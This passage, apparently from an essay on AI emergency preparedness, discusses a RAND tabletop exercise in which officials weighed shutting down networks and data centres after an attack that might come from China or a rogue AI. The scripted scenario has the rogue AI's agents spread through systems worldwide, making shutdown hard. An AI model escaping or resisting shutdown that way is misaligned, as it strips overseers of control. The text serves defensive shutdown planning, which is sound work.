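The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They saw an attack by China as an act of war, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought these responses were incompatible, so they badly wanted to know the source before choosing. This is useful evidence about the "obtain authority" step, because officials could spend days deciding what they are dealing with even if an operator is right that cutting the power would take ten minutes. The players also identified some measures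 that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised.

In all four runs, players questioned whether the government could carry out a wide shutdown of connected machines. They asked which systems they could switch off separately and which vulnerable infrastructure to unplug first, and they wanted a response plan written before any crisis. These are good questions for operators, but the 50 players were all current or former officials or policy analysts. Their doubts show what decision-makers may not know, but they don't show that a shutdown is impossible.

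The exercise also couldn't test how an AI system would behave, because RAND had written that part in advance. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, but the scenario had already put the AI's agents in systems all over the world. Players would presumably have been more confident if the AI had been in one building. They also couldn't discover that a breaker was stuck or that the plan had left out a battery, because nothing happened unless somebody said it did.

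A company could get more from such an exercise by including its own operators. Whenever a player announced that a site was off, an operator would have to explain who was in the building, which switches they used, how long it took and what the batteries did. The company could then try part of the plan on real equipment, as Allegro did when it cut the power to three racks. If everyone wrote down their predictions beforehand, with a percentage for each step, the drill would also test their judgment.
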